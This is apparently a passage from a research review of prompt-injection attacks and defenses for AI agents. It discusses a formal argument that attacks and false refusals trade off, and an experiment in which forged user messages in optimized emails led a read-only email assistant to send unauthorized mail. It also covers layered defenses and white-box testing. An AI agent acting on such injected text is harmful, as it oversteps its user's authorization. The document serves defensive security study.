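### The argument that agents may always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data can't fully solve prompt injection. In their example, an emailed request for a travel refund says the department head approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real. A defense that ignores everything in the email will also ignore genuine approvals.

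Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, the request is legitimate. In the other, an attacker has forged it. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability p in both:

chance of carrying out the attack = p

chance of refusing the legitimate request = 1 − p

The two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

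The proof applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show one always does. A verified sender identity, a lookup in company records or a question to the user can let an agent distinguish situations that would otherwise look the same. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that act alone on claims they can't check, and it doesn't show that every agent must be vulnerable to every attack.

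Their experiments suggest the problem is common in practice. They tested an email assistant whose user had authorized it only to read messages. An attacking model rewrote its emails up to 15 times in each of three separate attempts per scenario. It got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The attacking model's most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user.

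Attention gates might help against forgeries, because the software would label the whole email, including the fake quotation, as untrusted. Nobody appears to have tested this. But the gates can't distinguish a true approval from a false one, so a robustness claim about them should cover only text that the agent needs to read as information.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a model more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defense isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in a day. They also found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks.

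Supporters of layered defense reply that many attackers are neither skilled nor persistent. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attacks. Shilov and colleagues present their gates as one part of a larger defense, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend combining better judgment in the model with a separate system that verifies claims.

Two defenses that each let through 10% of attacks will together let through only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same attacks beat both. An attacker who knows about the defenses will look for attacks that beat both, so the developer has to test the combination.

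Defenses can also interfere with each other when combined. When Yan and colleagues tested complete phone tasks with a pop-up at the top of the screen, the agent finished 24.55% of tasks with a warning prompt alone, 30.36% with LaSM alone and 26.34% with both. On LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, adding LaSM to a different prompt lowered success from 97.0% to 87.4% for one style of small pop-up but raised it from 67.8% to 88.4% for a large one.

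A defense that only makes attacks harder is worth deploying if the combined system does better in adaptive tests and the loss of utility is acceptable. Heads of Security seems more useful when attackers don't have the model's weights, since it reduced the success of query-based attacks much more than it slowed white-box ones. But an operator shouldn't give an agent access to payments just because an attack now takes three times as long.

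### Whether white-box tests are too strict for closed models

A company that keeps its weights private can reasonably object to being judged by attacks that need them. The 2019 guide partly supports this objection by requiring attackers to stay within the developers' stated threat model. If a company claims only that its agent resists attackers who send queries, a gradient attack doesn't refute the claim. Under the guide, a threat model for a security defense should also describe a realistic attacker, and most people who plant text on websites will never have a closed model's weights.

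White-box testing is useful because secrecy may not last. The guide requires that a secret be easy to replace, but weights are hard to replace because a company whose weights leak can't cheaply train a different model of equal quality. A white-box test can also find weaknesses that a limited number of queries would miss, and the developers already have the access they need to run it.

White-box tests aren't always stricter, though. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian manipulated Claude Sonnet 4.6 without using its weights, and the emails they developed against it succeeded unchanged 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A company that passed a gradient test but didn't try text-based attacks like these would have missed a serious weakness.

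For a closed model, it is most useful to run both black-box and white-box tests and report the results separately. The black-box result, from attackers who know the design but not the weights, can support a claim about the current product. The white-box result shows how much that claim depends on keeping the weights secret. LaSM and Heads of Security protect open-weight models, so their developers can't object that attackers lack access to the weights.
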